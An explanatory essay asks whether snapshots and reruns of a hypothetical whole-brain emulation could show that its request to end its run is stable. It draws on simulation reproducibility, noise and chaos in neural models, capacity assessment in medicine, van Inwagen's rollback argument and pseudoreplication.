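# Testing the stability of an emulation's request to stop by snapshots and reruns

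## What are snapshots and reruns, and why test a request to stop with them?

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the working of one particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain's owner would. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report from Oxford University, describes the usual method: scan the structure of a brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. Nobody has done this for a human being, but such an emulation might one day ask for its run to end. Doctors receive similar requests from patients and have ways of judging whether a patient is fit to make one. Unlike doctors with a patient, researchers could save an emulation, return it to an earlier moment and run it again, so they could ask it the same question many times from the same point in its life. How much they could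 learn that way depends on what they save.

### An emulation and its state

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from an emulation, which also reproduces the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The same contrast applies to a stop request, which is an emulation's statement that it wants its run to end. A model trained on an unhappy person's diary could easily produce the same words, but they would be evidence about the diary. An emulation's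 words would come from the same processes that would have produced them in the original person's brain, which is the reason to treat them as a request. This does not settle whether the emulation feels anything. Sandberg and Bostrom rank an emulation that has experiences above one that only behaves like a particular person, but they do not examine the higher rank.

The state of an emulation, written x(t), is everything the program needs at time t in order to compute the next step. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation,

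x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)),

where I is the input (sounds, sights, a researcher's question), f is the rule that carries the state forward, and g turns the state into an output O, such as speech. Synapses in a real brain are noisy, so a faithful model would probably draw random numbers as it went. With r(t) for those numbers, the rule becomes x(t+1) = f(I(t), x(t), r(t)). A run therefore depends on its starting state, its inputs and its random numbers, and researchers can hold any of the three fixed while they vary the others.

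The contents of the state depend on how detailed the model is. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels. At the fourth, a network of spiking neurons, the state covers the wiring, the firing of each neuron and the current condition of each synapse. The fifth level adds voltages, currents and ion concentrations, and the sixth adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. Most participants in the 2007 workshop behind their report expected a human emulation to need something between the fourth level and the sixth. The choice of level limits any later test, because a snapshot can't save a variable that the model lacks. If low mood depends on slow chemical changes and the model has no chemistry, every run of the emulation will lack that part of the original person.

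Saving an emulation's state looks feasible, at least on paper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified neuron takes 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would take roughly 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, about a million times less than the 2 to 2.8 zettabytes they estimate for the raw images of one scanned human brain. The scan would be the hard part, and extra copies of the running state would take little storage by comparison.

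### Saving, restoring and branching

A snapshot, which engineers also call a checkpoint, is a complete saved state of an emulation at one moment, including the simulated body and surroundings and the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. A rerun is a new run that starts from a snapshot. Each run, including the first, is an instance.

Sandberg told Live Science, in *Uploading the Mind*, that an emulation restored from a backup would lack the memories it had formed since the backup. This is useful for testing a request to stop, because an instance restored to the moment before it asked would not remember asking and would have no reason to repeat the request for the sake of consistency.

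There are several ways of putting the question again, and they differ in what stays the same:

| Way of asking again | Starting state | Inputs | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking later in the same run | Changed | Changed | New |
| Exact replay | Restored | Same | Same |
| Fresh-noise rerun | Restored | Same | New |
| Fork (two or more runs from one snapshot) | Restored | Different in each branch | Same or new |

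Runs started from the same snapshot can diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations to differ from one another, and from the original brain, because of noise or chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny differences. They cite work showing that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. They do not count this divergence as failure as long as the emulation stays within the range expected of the original under the same noise. A request to stop may or may not recur when runs diverge, so researchers could measure its recurrence rate, the share of reruns in which it appears again.

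### Brain emulation in 2026

Science is still a long way from making any of this possible. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, only for small animals such as the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single synapses was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons fully checked. No team had recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution, so even a finished model would be hard to check against the living brain. Mapping also requires a dead brain, which technicians fix chemically and cut into very thin slices. With present methods, then, the person whose brain was emulated could not be asked whether they would have made the same request.

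Supercomputers can now simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press), Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, describes how researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024 on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. Simulating about five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of a team member's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, between a fifth and a tenth of the real number. We can learn something about supercomputers from the run, but very little about that person's mind. Schons expects the first human emulation within a few decades, but not in the next few years.

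In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems connected a model fly brain to a virtual body that walked, groomed itself and fed. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the announcement and the company's plan to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is more modest. About 140,000 simplified neurons with roughly 50 million connections drive the body through a handful of output neurons, and internal state, learning and the capacity of connections to change are "largely missing". A lasting wish would need these features, so saving and rerunning this fly would never reveal a preference whose stability could be tested.

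In September 2026 a team from the Janelia research campus in the United States, Cambridge University and Google Research published the connectome of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, some 166,700 neurons. Within two days a graduate student had used it, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, to fly a virtual insect around the game Minecraft. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了！* (2026), concluded that whole-brain emulation was coming within reach of hobby projects. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how such demonstrations work and found that most of those whose source he could trace did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. He explains that a connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their strength, their delay or the electrical properties of the cells. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".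 His conclusion is the more reliable one because he examined the methods, while the outlet relied on a video of a project whose code was still unpublished.

### Capacity and the stable choice

Medicine has an established way of handling a request from someone who may be confused, which is to assess their decisional capacity. *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988), by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso, draws the four abilities that make up this capacity from legal standards of competence: communicating a choice, understanding the relevant information, appreciating one's own situation and the consequences of the choice, and using the information rationally. Appreciation goes beyond understanding, because an emulation might understand that researchers sometimes end runs, yet believe that it is a patient in a hospital bed and that this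 doesn't apply to it. Investigators use the same four abilities to judge whether people can consent to research, as in *Competence of Depressed Patients for Consent to Research*, and an emulation under test would be a research subject too.

Many clinicians also want the choice to last. One of the abilities that emerged from interviews with Swedish psychiatrists in *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry* was making and communicating a stable choice, which included settling on a decision and controlling one's impulses. Swedish physicians who spoke about assisted dying, the medical practice closest to a stop request, likewise wanted the wish to be consistent over time. One of them, in *Views and experiences on writing certificates for assisted dying*, phrased the test as "Does this hold if things change?" Stability matters because nobody can act on a decision that reverses every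 hour, and because a doctor who acts on a passing wish cannot undo the mistake when the act is final. Frequent reversal may also be a sign that the mental state behind the answers is unsteady.

Lawyers and psychiatrists disagree about how much the stability of a decision should matter. According to *Neuroethics and treatment without consent*, lawyers may accept a decision made during a brief spell of capacity even if the patient later decides otherwise, while psychiatrists tend to see such decisions as products of an unreliable state of mind. So lawyers assess the decision at the moment it is made, while psychiatrists assess the person over time. A rerun bears more directly on the lawyers' question because it goes back to that moment.

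### Asking later and asking again

A clinician can repeat a question only by asking it later. *Admission to intensive care*, which deals with very old patients, describes capacity as a judgement about one decision at one time and recommends repeated assessment because capacity fluctuates so much in the critically ill. But by the second conversation the patient has slept well or badly, may have had a drug or seen her daughter, and remembers the first conversation. If her answer is different, the clinician knows that something changed it but often cannot tell what. If it is the same, her wish may be firm, or she may be sticking to what she said before. *Beyond Cognition* recounts that Appelbaum and Roth listed the stability of a patient's mental state over time and the effect of the setting as separate influences on competence. At the bedside, the patient's mental state and the setting tend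 to change together.

An experimenter with a snapshot can separate the effects of chance from those of circumstance. She can restore the saved state and ask the same question in the same words with new random numbers, so that any difference in the answers is due to chance. She can also restore the state several times and change who asks, what the emulation has just heard, or how comfortable its simulated body is. With enough runs to average out chance, the remaining differences come from circumstance. A patient's request may depend on chance as much as an emulation's does, but nobody can find out, because the doctor hears only one of the answers the patient might have given at that moment.

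Reruns do not show the experimenter whether the wish would last until the next morning, because every rerun from the snapshot starts with the same tiredness and confusion. To observe change over time, she has to let an instance keep running after the emulation has asked her to end the run. Doctors who make a patient wait face a similar objection, though they cannot get a second answer without the wait.

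### A request at minute 41

In an invented case, researchers run an emulation of a volunteer and save snapshots at minutes 0, 20 and 40. At minute 41 the emulation asks them to end its run. (These are minutes of the emulation's own time; at the speed of the Fudan simulation, 41 minutes would take 82 hours by the clock.) It speaks fluently but confuses names and dates, for example calling the researcher by a former colleague's name and getting the year wrong. It doesn't mention the three snapshots, though the researchers could restart it from any of them.

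The emulation clearly has one of the four abilities, communicating a choice. Its fluency is not evidence that it has the other three, and its mistakes are evidence against them, though not conclusive. *Admission to intensive care* warns against equating cognitive impairment with incapacity, since patients with mild to moderate impairment may still be able to take part in decisions about the goals of their treatment. A patient who has the year wrong can still be clear that she wants to go home. The researchers are therefore unsure whether the emulation has capacity, but they have options that no doctor has. They can restore minute 40, one minute before the request, and see whether the emulation asks again. They can go back to minute 20 or minute 0, when it may have been less confused, and ask it then whether it wants to stop. They can also start ten copies and question each under different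 conditions.

Reruns raise two questions. The first is whether a request that recurs in nine runs out of ten is any more the volunteer's own than one that recurs in three, and whether either figure is evidence about capacity. The second is what a rerun does to the emulation. If an emulation can suffer, a rerun from minute 40 may put an instance through the same experience that led it to ask to stop. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, regards the moral status of even animal emulations as uncertain. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on emulation, asks in its *Ethics Framework* who is responsible for an emulated mind's wellbeing, and wants an answer before the technology matures. Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately left ethics and consciousness out of their survey of the field. The researchers in the invented case cannot leave them out, because each instance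 they start to learn more about the request may also want to stop.

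## What does rerunning the same snapshot show?

In the invented case, the researchers' latest snapshot from before the request is from minute 40, so they would probably rerun that one first. An exact replay and a rerun with new random numbers would look much the same to an observer, because in both the emulation resumes at minute 40 and talks for a minute. But the researchers can learn whether the request depends on chance only if they change the random numbers.

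### Exact replay

An exact replay of a deterministic program must end the same way as the first run, because a given state, input and set of random numbers allow only one next state. The random numbers repeat because the program generates them from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. If the state, input and random numbers all match at minute 40, every later state matches too, and the emulation asks to stop in the same words and with the same pauses. Ten replays would therefore give ten requests whether the emulation had wanted to stop for weeks or had asked because of a passing fluctuation, so the count is no evidence of stability.

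A replay is useful when researchers doubt the record of the first run. Suppose a memory chip failed half a minute after the snapshot and turned a 0 into a 1 in the emulation's state. A replay on working hardware would lack the error and diverge from the log at that point, showing the researchers that the request followed a hardware fault. If the replay still ended in a request, they could conclude that the emulation would have asked without the fault. If it didn't, they would have good reason to doubt that the original request was the emulation's own.

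A replay can also expose tampering. Someone who wanted the emulation kept running could delete the request from the log, and someone who wanted it stopped could insert one. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying the output of language models, explains that such cheating is easy to catch when a computation is deterministic, because a checker can rerun it and look for an exact match. A replay would also expose a remark that someone made to the emulation and then cut from the input record. The replayed emulation would not hear the remark, so it would soon diverge from the log. The check assumes that the snapshot is genuine, since anyone who could alter the snapshot and generate a new log from it would pass.

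The other use is to observe what nobody recorded the first time. If the model advanced in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a common choice in brain simulation, a minute would contain 600,000 steps. Saving the full state at each step would take roughly 0.8 to 1.6 zettabytes, nearly as much as the raw images of the whole brain scan. Researchers would instead keep the speech and a small selection of neural activity, then replay the minute if they needed more. They might want to know whether activity in the model's pain pathways rose before the request, or whether the emulation still believed the researcher was its former colleague when it spoke. To avoid changing the run, their recording software could not draw random numbers from the emulation's sequence or change the order of its arithmetic. Researchers who suspect that a replayed instance can suffer would also want to collect everything they need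 in one replay.

### Why replays can differ by accident

Computers round after every addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On a machine that kept only three significant digits, (1000 − 1000) + 0.4 would give 0.4, while 1000 + (−1000 + 0.4) would give 0, because −999.6 rounds to −1000. Real machines keep many more digits, but the order can still change the total. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a graphics processor that divides a sum among parallel threads can return different totals depending on the order in which the threads run. This could happen at every step of an emulation, since each neuron adds up currents from thousands of synapses, and the spikes that cause those currents may arrive from other processors in a different order on each run.

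Changing the hardware makes exact reruns harder. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that a single graphics processor will usually repeat its own results, but different processor models may add numbers in different orders. The multiplication units in several generations of Nvidia chips also round differently, in ways Nvidia has not officially documented. A snapshot saved on one generation of hardware might therefore have no exact replay on the next, unless programmers had planned for it.

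In *Reproducing Polychronization*, Pauli, Weidel and colleagues (2018) tried to reproduce a well-known network of 1,000 simulated neurons that Eugene Izhikevich had published with its source code. They used NEST, a widely used simulator of spiking neurons, and copied the wiring, the starting voltages and the order of random stimulation from Izhikevich's program. Even after they had fixed the large discrepancies, the two versions could match spike for spike for several hours of simulated time and then diverge completely, because an unstable method of calculation magnified tiny rounding differences. One of these differences came from writing 0.04 × v × v + 5 × v where Izhikevich had written (0.04 × v + 5) × v, which is equivalent in ordinary algebra. Once they had put every operation in the original order, the two versions agreed for the full 18,000 simulated seconds.

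Higher numerical precision helps simulations match exactly. *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024) simulated a standard model of a small patch of cortex on reprogrammable chips and compared the results with those of the NEST simulator. The double-precision simulators, which store each number with about sixteen significant digits, matched NEST spike for spike. The single-precision ones did not, mainly because they added incoming currents in a different order. The differences were much smaller than those between two NEST runs with different seeds, so they would hardly matter to someone studying average activity. But checking a log for tampering requires exact equality, so even these small differences would matter there.

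The NEST simulator is designed to make runs repeatable. The user sets a single seed, and NEST divides the network among a chosen number of "virtual processes", each with its own stream of random numbers derived from that seed. As long as the number of virtual processes stays the same, the results should be identical however the user spreads them over processors and threads. If the number changes, neurons receive different random numbers even with the same seed. The results can also depend on the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, because compilers come with different methods for generating random values. So the researchers would have to save the number of virtual processes and the exact version of the software along with the snapshot.

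Plesser (2023), replying to a NEST user in *Results of simulation using `fixed_indegree` seem to depend on `total_num_virtual_procs`*, writes that two runs under identical circumstances must give identical results, "otherwise something is wrong with the simulator". A replay that departs from the log is therefore a warning to the emulation's researchers, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a fault, forgery or a change in the order of some sum. A third run would narrow down the cause. If the second and third runs agree with each other but not with the log, the problem lies in the first run or its record. If all three differ, the system can't replay exactly, and the supposed replays were reruns with a little accidental noise.

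### Fresh noise

To rerun a snapshot with fresh noise, researchers give the random number generator a new seed, which in NEST can be any whole number from 1 to 2,147,483,647. In an ordinary simulation the seed also affects the wiring and starting voltages, but an emulation gets those from its snapshot, so a new seed would change only the random events during the run.

NEST's developers estimate that a typical model uses about four random numbers per neuron per step to produce background input. At that rate, an emulation of 86 billion neurons would use about 200 quadrillion between minute 40 and minute 41. Some of them might represent real randomness in the brain. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, a model of 31,346 neurons from a rat's cortex includes synapses that sometimes fail to release their chemical messenger, synapses that release it spontaneously, and ion channels that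 open and close at random. The modellers adjusted each source of noise to match the variability measured in experiments.

Reruns can easily share the same noise by mistake. NEST uses a default seed if the user doesn't choose one, and its developers warn that every simulation will then run on the same random numbers. A team that forgot to change the seed would replay the same run ten times, get ten requests to stop and might report a perfectly stable wish. Before believing that result, the team would need to check that the neural activity differed between the runs.

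### How far one spike spreads

Experiments and simulations suggest that small disturbances in the cortex spread very fast, so a few random events at single synapses might affect something as large as a decision. *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (London, Roth and colleagues, 2010) reports recordings from neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. One extra spike in one neuron led to about 28 additional spikes among the neurons it connected to. The paper calculates that this amplification produces random variation of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts in a neuron's voltage, which carries no information about the outside world. It concludes that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire and much less on the exact timing of spikes.

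In *Large-scale model of mammalian thalamocortical systems*, Izhikevich and Edelman (2008) simulated a million neurons and almost half a billion synapses, arranged according to a scan of a human brain, and let the network run until it could sustain its own activity without any noise. Then, as researchers might do with an emulation, they started two runs from the same state, with one extra spike in a single frontal cortex neuron in one of them. The runs looked alike at first, but within half a second the extra spike had changed the activity of every neuron. On average, it took 400 milliseconds for the overall electrical activity of the two runs to differ by one standard deviation. It made no significant difference which neuron they chose or whether they added or removed a spike. A single small voltage change in one neuron took longer to spread and often had no effect. The runs diverged faster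 in larger networks.

The minute between the snapshot and the request contains 150 periods of 400 milliseconds. If a human emulation behaved like this model, reruns with different noise would have no single spikes in common by the time the emulation spoke. Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure whether their result showed that single spikes are too volatile to matter and only statistical patterns count, or that every spike helps to shape what the brain does next. If only statistical patterns count, the emulation could easily make the same request in each rerun, because it might still have the same mood, memories and reasons even with entirely different spikes. If every spike matters, a single one might decide whether the emulation asks to stop at all.

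Other evidence suggests that what a brain attends to can steady its activity. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice feeling objects with their whiskers. More than 70 per cent of the spikes came within milliseconds of a touch, and the number of spikes often varied as little from one touch to the next as is theoretically possible. Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2018), in *Interplay of synaptic noise and chaos determines limits of cortical reliability*, found that sensory input could make simulated neurons fire at reliable times even though the model's activity was chaotic. An emulation that has just heard a direct question may therefore answer more consistently than one left to its own thoughts. But a neuron's response to touch is very different from a decision about whether to go on living,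 and none of these experiments traced the effects of a disturbance through to a choice.

### The recurrence rate

If the emulation asks to stop in k of n fresh-noise reruns, its recurrence rate is k/n. With more reruns, this figure approaches an underlying probability:

p = P(request within the time window | saved state, inputs, noise model).

Besides the saved state, p depends on how long the researchers listen and what they count as a request. An instance that asks at minute 43 counts as a recurrence if they listen for five minutes but not if they listen for one. "I'd rather not do this any more" might be a wish to end the run or to end the conversation. Pauli and colleagues showed how much such rules can matter when they reexamined Izhikevich's method for counting groups of neurons that fire in a fixed sequence. The method counted only groups with a chain at least seven neurons long. Lowering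 the minimum to five raised the count from 4,305 to 27,116, and raising it to ten cut the count to 608. They found no scientific reason for choosing seven. To avoid the same problem, the emulation researchers would have to fix their window and their definition of a request before starting any reruns.

The modellers choose the noise model, and a simple calculation shows its effect. Suppose an emulation asks to stop whenever its urge to stop, on some scale, exceeds 10 at minute 41, and that noise shifts this urge by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Without noise, emulation A would have an urge of 10.5 and emulation B an urge of 9.5.

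| Standard deviation of the noise | Recurrence rate of A | Recurrence rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% |
| 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% |

A and B look like opposites without noise and almost the same with a lot of noise, even though their urges differ by one unit at every noise level. A figure of 69 per cent therefore depends partly on A and partly on how noisy the engineers chose to make its synapses.

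A brain is more complicated than a single urge plus noise. Nolte and colleagues switched different sources of noise on and off in their model, and runs from identical starting points always diverged to a similarly high level of variability. The choice of noise sources mainly changed how quickly the runs diverged, and noise at the synapses had the greatest effect. If decisions behaved the same way, the amount of noise would matter a great deal for a snapshot taken half a second before the request and much less for one taken a minute before. Their study measured the voltages of neurons in a small piece of simulated cortex, so this is still a guess about a whole emulation.

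Pauli and colleagues ran their exact copy of Izhikevich's network with 100 different seeds. In 87 runs the network settled into a fast rhythm of about 60 cycles per second, and in 13 into a slower one of about 40, which Izhikevich had not reported. They then rebuilt the network in the usual way, with NEST's own random routines and standard arithmetic. The firing rates and connection strengths closely matched the original's, but now only 14 runs settled into the fast rhythm and 86 into the slow one. They did not investigate why. Their seeds also changed the wiring and the starting voltages, so these were not reruns of one snapshot, but the results of rerunning an emulation could also depend on how it was implemented. If the fast rhythm had been a request to stop, two careful teams using these different versions would have reported recurrence rates of 87 and 14 per cent.

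Engineers' usual checks might not catch this. In a typical check, *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) compares 15 minutes of activity simulated on a new kind of chip with a NEST run, using firing rates, the regularity of each neuron's spikes and the correlations between neurons. These are sensible ways to show that two simulators agree when their spikes can't match exactly. But Pauli and colleagues' two versions also agreed on general measures of this kind and still favoured different rhythms. Anyone relying on a recurrence rate would have to compare the rate itself across implementations.

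Noise can even affect the model of the individual. *Adolescent maturation of cortical excitation-inhibition ratio based on individualized biophysical network modeling* fitted simulated brains to individual people and estimated the balance between excitation and inhibition in each region. Rerunning the same fitted models with only the seed changed gave estimates that agreed fairly well, with an average reliability of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. Repeating the whole fitting process with a different sequence of random numbers lowered the reliability to 0.47, which the paper calls poor. If a scan didn't show everything and emulators had to fit some of a volunteer's brain in a similar way, a different sequence might produce a slightly different emulation, with a different recurrence rate.

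The researchers have to choose a noise model, but they can test how much their choice matters. They could base the noise on measurements from living tissue, as in the model of the rat's cortex, and then repeat the reruns with somewhat more and somewhat less of it. If the rate stayed near 70 per cent across the plausible range, it would be a property of the emulation's state at minute 40. If it moved from 95 to 55 per cent, they could conclude little until somebody had measured the noise better.

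### The rollback argument

In 2000 Peter van Inwagen used imagined reruns to argue against libertarianism, the view that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism. He argued that a choice that is not determined in advance is a matter of chance. Suppose Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing in the state of the world or the laws of nature settles what she will do. She lies, and God then returns the universe to the moment before her choice and lets events unfold again, thousands of times. In van Inwagen's figures, which Peped's *Van Inwagen’s Libertarianism* reproduces, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after about a hundred replays, and the counts are 493 and 508 after about a thousand. By then, he suggests, anyone watching would be convinced that the outcome of the next replay was a matter of chance. If it is, then so was her original choice.

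Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance* (2013), sets out van Inwagen's argument as a chain of premises. If Alice's choice is undetermined, the proportion of lies would almost certainly settle on a definite number as the replays went on. If it would settle, lying had a definite probability before she chose. An act with a definite probability can't be free, so an undetermined act is never free. Most critics had attacked the premise that a definite probability rules out freedom, but Buchak challenges the premise that the proportion would settle. Van Inwagen bases that premise on the law of large numbers, which says that the results of repeated trials approach their underlying probability. But the law applies only if there is one fixed probability in every trial, and the argument is supposed to establish that Alice's choice has one. Alice could lie once, tell the truth 9 times, lie 90 times, tell the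 truth 900 times and so on, so that the proportion of lies keeps swinging between roughly 1/11 and 10/11. Nothing in van Inwagen's story makes this unlikely. Buchak adds that we could never test how a person's choices would behave under replay.

With an emulation, the researchers do the replaying instead of God, and Buchak's objection no longer applies because the programmers have given every random event a fixed probability. Each fresh-noise rerun starts from the same state and draws its numbers in the same way, so it has the same chance of ending in a request, and the law of large numbers holds. In a simulator like NEST, the underlying rate is the fraction of the 2,147,483,647 possible seeds that lead to a request. Pruss (2022) lists the possible results of a long series of replays: the proportion of replays with a given choice settles somewhere between 0 and 1, every choice is the same,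 or the proportion never settles. In an emulation, a proportion that never settled would point to a software fault, perhaps something left over from one rerun that affected the next.

This doesn't prove van Inwagen right about people. Buchak suggests that free acts might have no definite probability, but admits that this is hard to defend for anyone who thinks decisions can be described in the ordinary way, as small physical events. An emulation is built on such a description. Someone who accepts her suggestion could say that the emulation's choices have fixed probabilities and the volunteer's didn't, so the emulation lacks the volunteer's freedom however often it asks to stop. The recurrence rate couldn't settle that dispute, because it would converge whichever view is right.

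The remaining premise is that a definite probability rules out freedom. Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* (2011) sides with van Inwagen, arguing that libertarians have no plausible way to distinguish an undetermined choice from the output of an obvious randomiser, which nobody would call free. Cogley's *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism* (2015) replies that a person may have as much control as she needs even if she would have done something else in another replay. I might take the job today and turn it down in a rerun, for my own reasons each time. Cogley's position fits medical practice better. Doctors assessing capacity don't ask whether the patient's neurons could have fired differently, and if a definite probability of choosing otherwise made a choice invalid, everybody's choices might be invalid.

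### What 70 requests in 100 would say

Suppose the emulation asks to stop in 70 of 100 fresh-noise reruns from minute 40. Van Inwagen's reasoning suggests one reading, that the request depended on chance, like the toss of a biased coin. In the other 30 reruns, the emulation started with the same memories and mood but didn't ask to stop. If the researchers end the run, they make permanent a result that different noise could have reversed. The emulation's apparent sincerity doesn't remove this problem, because it presumably sounded just as sincere when it didn't ask to stop.

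On the other reading, the 70 per cent measures how strongly the emulation leans towards stopping. A person torn over a hard decision may well have a similar rate, and we usually still accept her choice as a decision. On this view, noise affects whether and when the emulation expresses its wish, but the wish itself comes from the state that all hundred instances share. A rate of 2 per cent would be much harder to explain this way and would suggest that the original request was a fluke.

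The figure of 70 fits both readings, so the researchers would have to look at what the instances said. If all 70 requests mention the same thing, such as pain or the loss of a family, then noise affected whether the emulation asked to stop, and something stable determined what it said. If one instance asks because it thinks it is late for a train and another because it thinks the researcher is an impostor, there may be no single wish behind the repeated words "stop this". The 30 runs without a request matter just as much. They are evidence of a divided mind if those instances say they want to carry on, but hardly evidence against the wish if the instances were still talking about something else when the minute ran out. The researchers could find out whether those instances share the wish by letting them run longer or asking them directly.

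Even if every rerun made the request, that would show only that the state at minute 40 leads to it. A defect in the scan or model, inherited by every rerun, could produce that result as easily as a settled wish could. There is also no obvious rate at which a request becomes firm enough to act on. Requiring 95 in 100 would hold the emulation to a stricter standard than any hospital applies to its patients, whose own rates nobody has ever measured.

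## If the request keeps recurring, is it a settled wish?

If every rerun from minute 40 ended in a request to stop, the researchers would know that the emulation's answer was reliable (the same test gives the same result each time) but not that it was valid (it expresses what the emulation wants). A ruler with a worn first centimetre gives the same wrong length for a table every day. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, recommend checking any test of an emulation for both properties. They also say that a suffering emulation might ask its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. They don't discuss how to check such a request, but both properties apply to it too.

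A request can be reliable without being valid if it comes from a shared fault, a defect in the scan or model that every rerun from the same snapshot inherits. Linssen and Koene describe how such defects could arise. Proofreading a fruit fly larva's wiring diagram suggested that some connections were missing, and similar gaps in a human scan could erase or distort memories. A simulation that advances in steps that are too long can make neurons fire in unison when they shouldn't. Rerunning with new random numbers would not repair either defect. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?*, add that an emulation's mental disorder could come either from the brain it copies or from flaws its builders introduce. Despair from either source would be present in every rerun.

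### A wish that came from an electrode

Doctors have seen a technical cause produce a wish to die. *Transient Acute Depression Induced by High-Frequency Deep-Brain Stimulation* (Bejjani, Damier and colleagues, 1999) describes a 65-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease and no history of depression. Ten days after surgeons implanted electrodes on both sides of her brain, doctors tested the contacts one at a time. When they switched on the lowest contact on the left, her face showed profound sadness within five seconds. She wept and told them, "I no longer wish to live". When they asked if she was in pain, she said no, she was fed up with life and everything was useless. She was alert and had no hallucinations. The doctors stopped the current after seven minutes, and the depression went away in less than 90 seconds. She then laughed and joked for five minutes.

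The doctors repeated the stimulation on two later days without telling her whether the current was real. Both times the depression came back, and pretending to switch the current on or off had no effect. The contact responsible was 2 millimetres below the place where stimulation relieved her Parkinson's symptoms. On the second day, when she had taken her Parkinson's medication, she was agitated and cried more. In another session, eight months after the operation, the sadness was milder. A fault can therefore recur with enough variation to look like an ordinary mood.

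Persistence is not a reliable sign of a settled wish. *Stimulation dependent induction of fear and depression in deep brain stimulation* (Sabolek, Uttner and colleagues, 2009) describes a 58-year-old man who developed major depression after deep brain stimulation surgery. Treatment did not relieve it, but it disappeared abruptly when his doctors reprogrammed the stimulator to use a different contact. Repeatedly asking him about his mood before then would only have confirmed the depression.

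Both patients were reporting accurately. As far as anyone can tell, the current made the woman want to die during those seven minutes. We discount that wish because she did not hold it in her life before or after. An emulation with a damaged scan may have no such life for comparison, because the damage may have been there since its first second. We accept the choices of people born with unusual brains as their own, so someone could argue that the emulation's request deserves the same respect. That argument is much weaker if the damage affects how the emulation expresses its wish rather than the wish itself. If damage to the language areas made it say "stop" when it meant "wait", nobody should act on the word, however often it recurred.

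### One snapshot, one witness

Ecologists use the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of reading too much into repeated measurements. In one example from Hurlbert (1984), *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, a researcher wants to know whether maple leaves rot at different speeds at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres in a lake. She puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth. If the two groups rot at different speeds, she has learned only that the two spots differ, since two spots at the same depth might have differed as much. Hurlbert examined 176 ecological field experiments and found pseudoreplication in 27 per cent of them, and in 48 per cent of those that used statistical tests.

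The snapshot is like the spot on the lake bed, and the reruns are like the bags. A hundred reruns with fresh noise are separate trials of what the state at minute 40 leads to, so they give a sound estimate of the recurrence rate. But they are not independent evidence of what the emulation wants, because any defect in the snapshot affects them all. Hurlbert gives a similar warning about aquaria that share a water supply, since contamination can reach every tank and look like an effect of the experiment.

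Collecting more data of the same kind can make a false conclusion more likely. Hurlbert imagines a field with 52 beetles per square metre in one half and 50 in the other. An ecologist sprays one half with a herbicide that doesn't affect beetles. With three samples from each half, a standard test wrongly shows an effect of the herbicide 6 per cent of the time. This rises to 9 per cent with ten samples and 16 per cent with thirty, and it approaches certainty as the number of samples grows. The difference between the halves is real, but the herbicide didn't cause it. Likewise, a thousand requests in a thousand reruns would be excellent evidence that something in the snapshot leads to the request, but a careless team could report them as equally good evidence of a wish.

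Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove a similar result about juries. Condorcet's classic theorem holds that if jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large enough jury is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and List object that jurors in a courtroom all rely on the same evidence, so as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Depending on how strictly a court defines reasonable doubt, even a very large jury may be unable to establish guilt. Reruns are like these jurors because they all rely on the same snapshot.

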